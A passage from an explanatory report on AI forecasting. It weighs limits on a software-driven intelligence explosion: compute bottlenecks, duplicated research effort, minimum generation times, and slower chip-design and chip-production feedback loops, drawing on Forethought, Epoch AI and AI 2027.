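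This is somewhat optimistic because Greenblatt's conversion begins with AIs at the level of top experts, while the model begins with AIs only as good as the researchers they replace. If those researchers are at the median, the AI first has to close the gap between the median and the top expert. Six years' worth of progress would then leave it two such gaps ahead of the top expert, which only just meets the standard.

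The median case also shows how fixed computing power slows the end of the process. If each gap takes two years' worth of progress, an AI at the level of top experts needs four years' worth to get two gaps ahead. With median inputs, the model's equations imply that this would take about ten months. Progress stops accelerating about halfway through, when r falls below 1, but it remains fast. The next two years' worth would take another 17 months.

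Those 17 months matter if breadth takes one more gap, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed. They calculated that this part of the last step would take between ten days and three weeks. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their own exact numbers, and a higher r or a more distant limit would shorten the delay. But the comparison suggests that an AI could gain the necessary depth from software alone and still take more than a year to gain breadth.

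Greenblatt's conversion measures only depth, and more effective compute may not produce breadth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the amount of work an AI can do with each chip from the share of research tasks it can do at all. A thousandfold gain in efficiency lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but if none of them can judge a witness's honesty, none can do all of a trial lawyer's job.

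The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at fields where no program can score the results. An AI could then reach the highest possible level in mathematics while remaining worse than people at other work.

### Too few chips for experiments, too many researchers

A company that can't buy more chips also can't run many more experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a standard economic formula for this problem. If researchers and chips matter equally, and today's amount of each counts as 1, the pace of research is

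pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, replacement is fairly difficult. L^ρ then shrinks toward zero as L grows, so if C stays at 1, the pace can't exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's, however many superintelligent researchers there are.

AI 2027 forecasts that research will run at 250 to 2,000 times the human pace during the last step. If the speedup were limited to 30 times, the forecast's 95 years of human-only research would take more than three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland would reply that superhuman researchers choose much better experiments, so they can exceed any limit based only on the number of experiments. There would be no such limit if ρ were zero or above.

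The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited data, a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, so experiments may not have to grow that much. AI companies could help settle the question by publishing how they divide their chips between experiments and other uses.

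With too many researchers, some may also duplicate each other's work. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. Two identical factories produce twice as many cars as one, but two identical research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless. Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well a company can divide up their work and combine the results.

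Davidson and Houlden account for duplicated effort, but they assume it stays equally severe however many researchers there are. They estimate that 1,000 times as many researchers would provide about 63 times as much research labour. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a fast-growing workforce could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving those that are harder to share. If the exponent in Davidson and Houlden's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the same workforce would provide only about 8 times as much labour. We can't tell from historical data which exponent is closer to the truth, because the number of human researchers has never grown so quickly.

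This objection probably applies more to depth than to breadth. A company can assign one group of AIs to tax law and another to virology, and neither repeats the other's work. But finding a better way for AI to learn from a few examples may take a series of ideas, each depending on the last. DeepMind's definition of ASI counts what many copies achieve together, so duplicated work also makes the definition harder to meet than the number of copies suggests.

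### The time each round of improvement takes

Faster research helps only once the company has put the results to use. An AI finds an improvement, the company uses it to build a better AI, and that AI starts looking for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, then after another year, then after another six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

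Ord's main result is that this kind of runaway growth is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, however large the improvement in each round. If no round can take less than three months, there can be at most four a year. If each round improves the AI by the same proportion, progress speeds up as the rounds get shorter, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off as the AI approaches a limit.

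A last step of 58 days is too short for even one large training run at today's pace, so a run that began before the step would have to supply everything the AI still lacked. Some improvement loops are faster. An AI can take seconds to redesign the software that gives it tools and instructions, and further training of an existing model can take days. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The company could fit eight weekly rounds into the last step, but each would have to close more than a third of a gap to meet the forecast.

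Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the company uses some software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the speed of progress doubles. This barely changed their results. But they assumed training could keep getting shorter, and Ord doubts that it could do so indefinitely.

Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an unlimited explosion. If a company found that r was 1.5 this year, we still wouldn't know how far r would fall before ASI, or how short the generation time could become. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times were approaching a minimum.

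Steady exponential progress could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Waiting for better chips or more factories

If software progress stalled between a SIAR and ASI, the company could still reach ASI with more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two further feedback loops. AI could design better chips, which would run better AI, or AI and robots could build more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop on its own.

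| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 3 months to train a new system | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Better chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| More chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The slower feedback loops, in chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate. Each past doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar could buy, and twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90% when chip production is included. These estimates don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

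In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves quickly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. By Greenblatt's conversion, that is three years' worth of progress, or one and a half gaps. An AI that began at the level of the top experts would become far better than them, but would still need about another tenfold increase in effective compute to get two gaps ahead.

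The company might get part of this at once by moving chips from customers to training, but it would have to wait for the rest. If training compute grew fivefold each year, a tenfold increase would take about 17 months. It could take longer because larger projects need more preparation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* illustrates this with a projection in which every tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year of delay. In that projection, a computing cluster that would otherwise arrive around 2030 arrives around 2035.

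A SIAR might not be able to speed this up much, because chip design is a field it has yet to master. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experts to apprentices outside AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and engineers have to test new designs physically. If an AI needs more chips to excel in other fields, but can't get better chips quickly until it excels at chip design, human engineers will still set much of the pace.

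The last step would also involve more people if it depended on chips. One company could complete a software-driven last step in secret on its own computers, but to get better chips it would need manufacturers and equipment makers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments could delay the work or set conditions.
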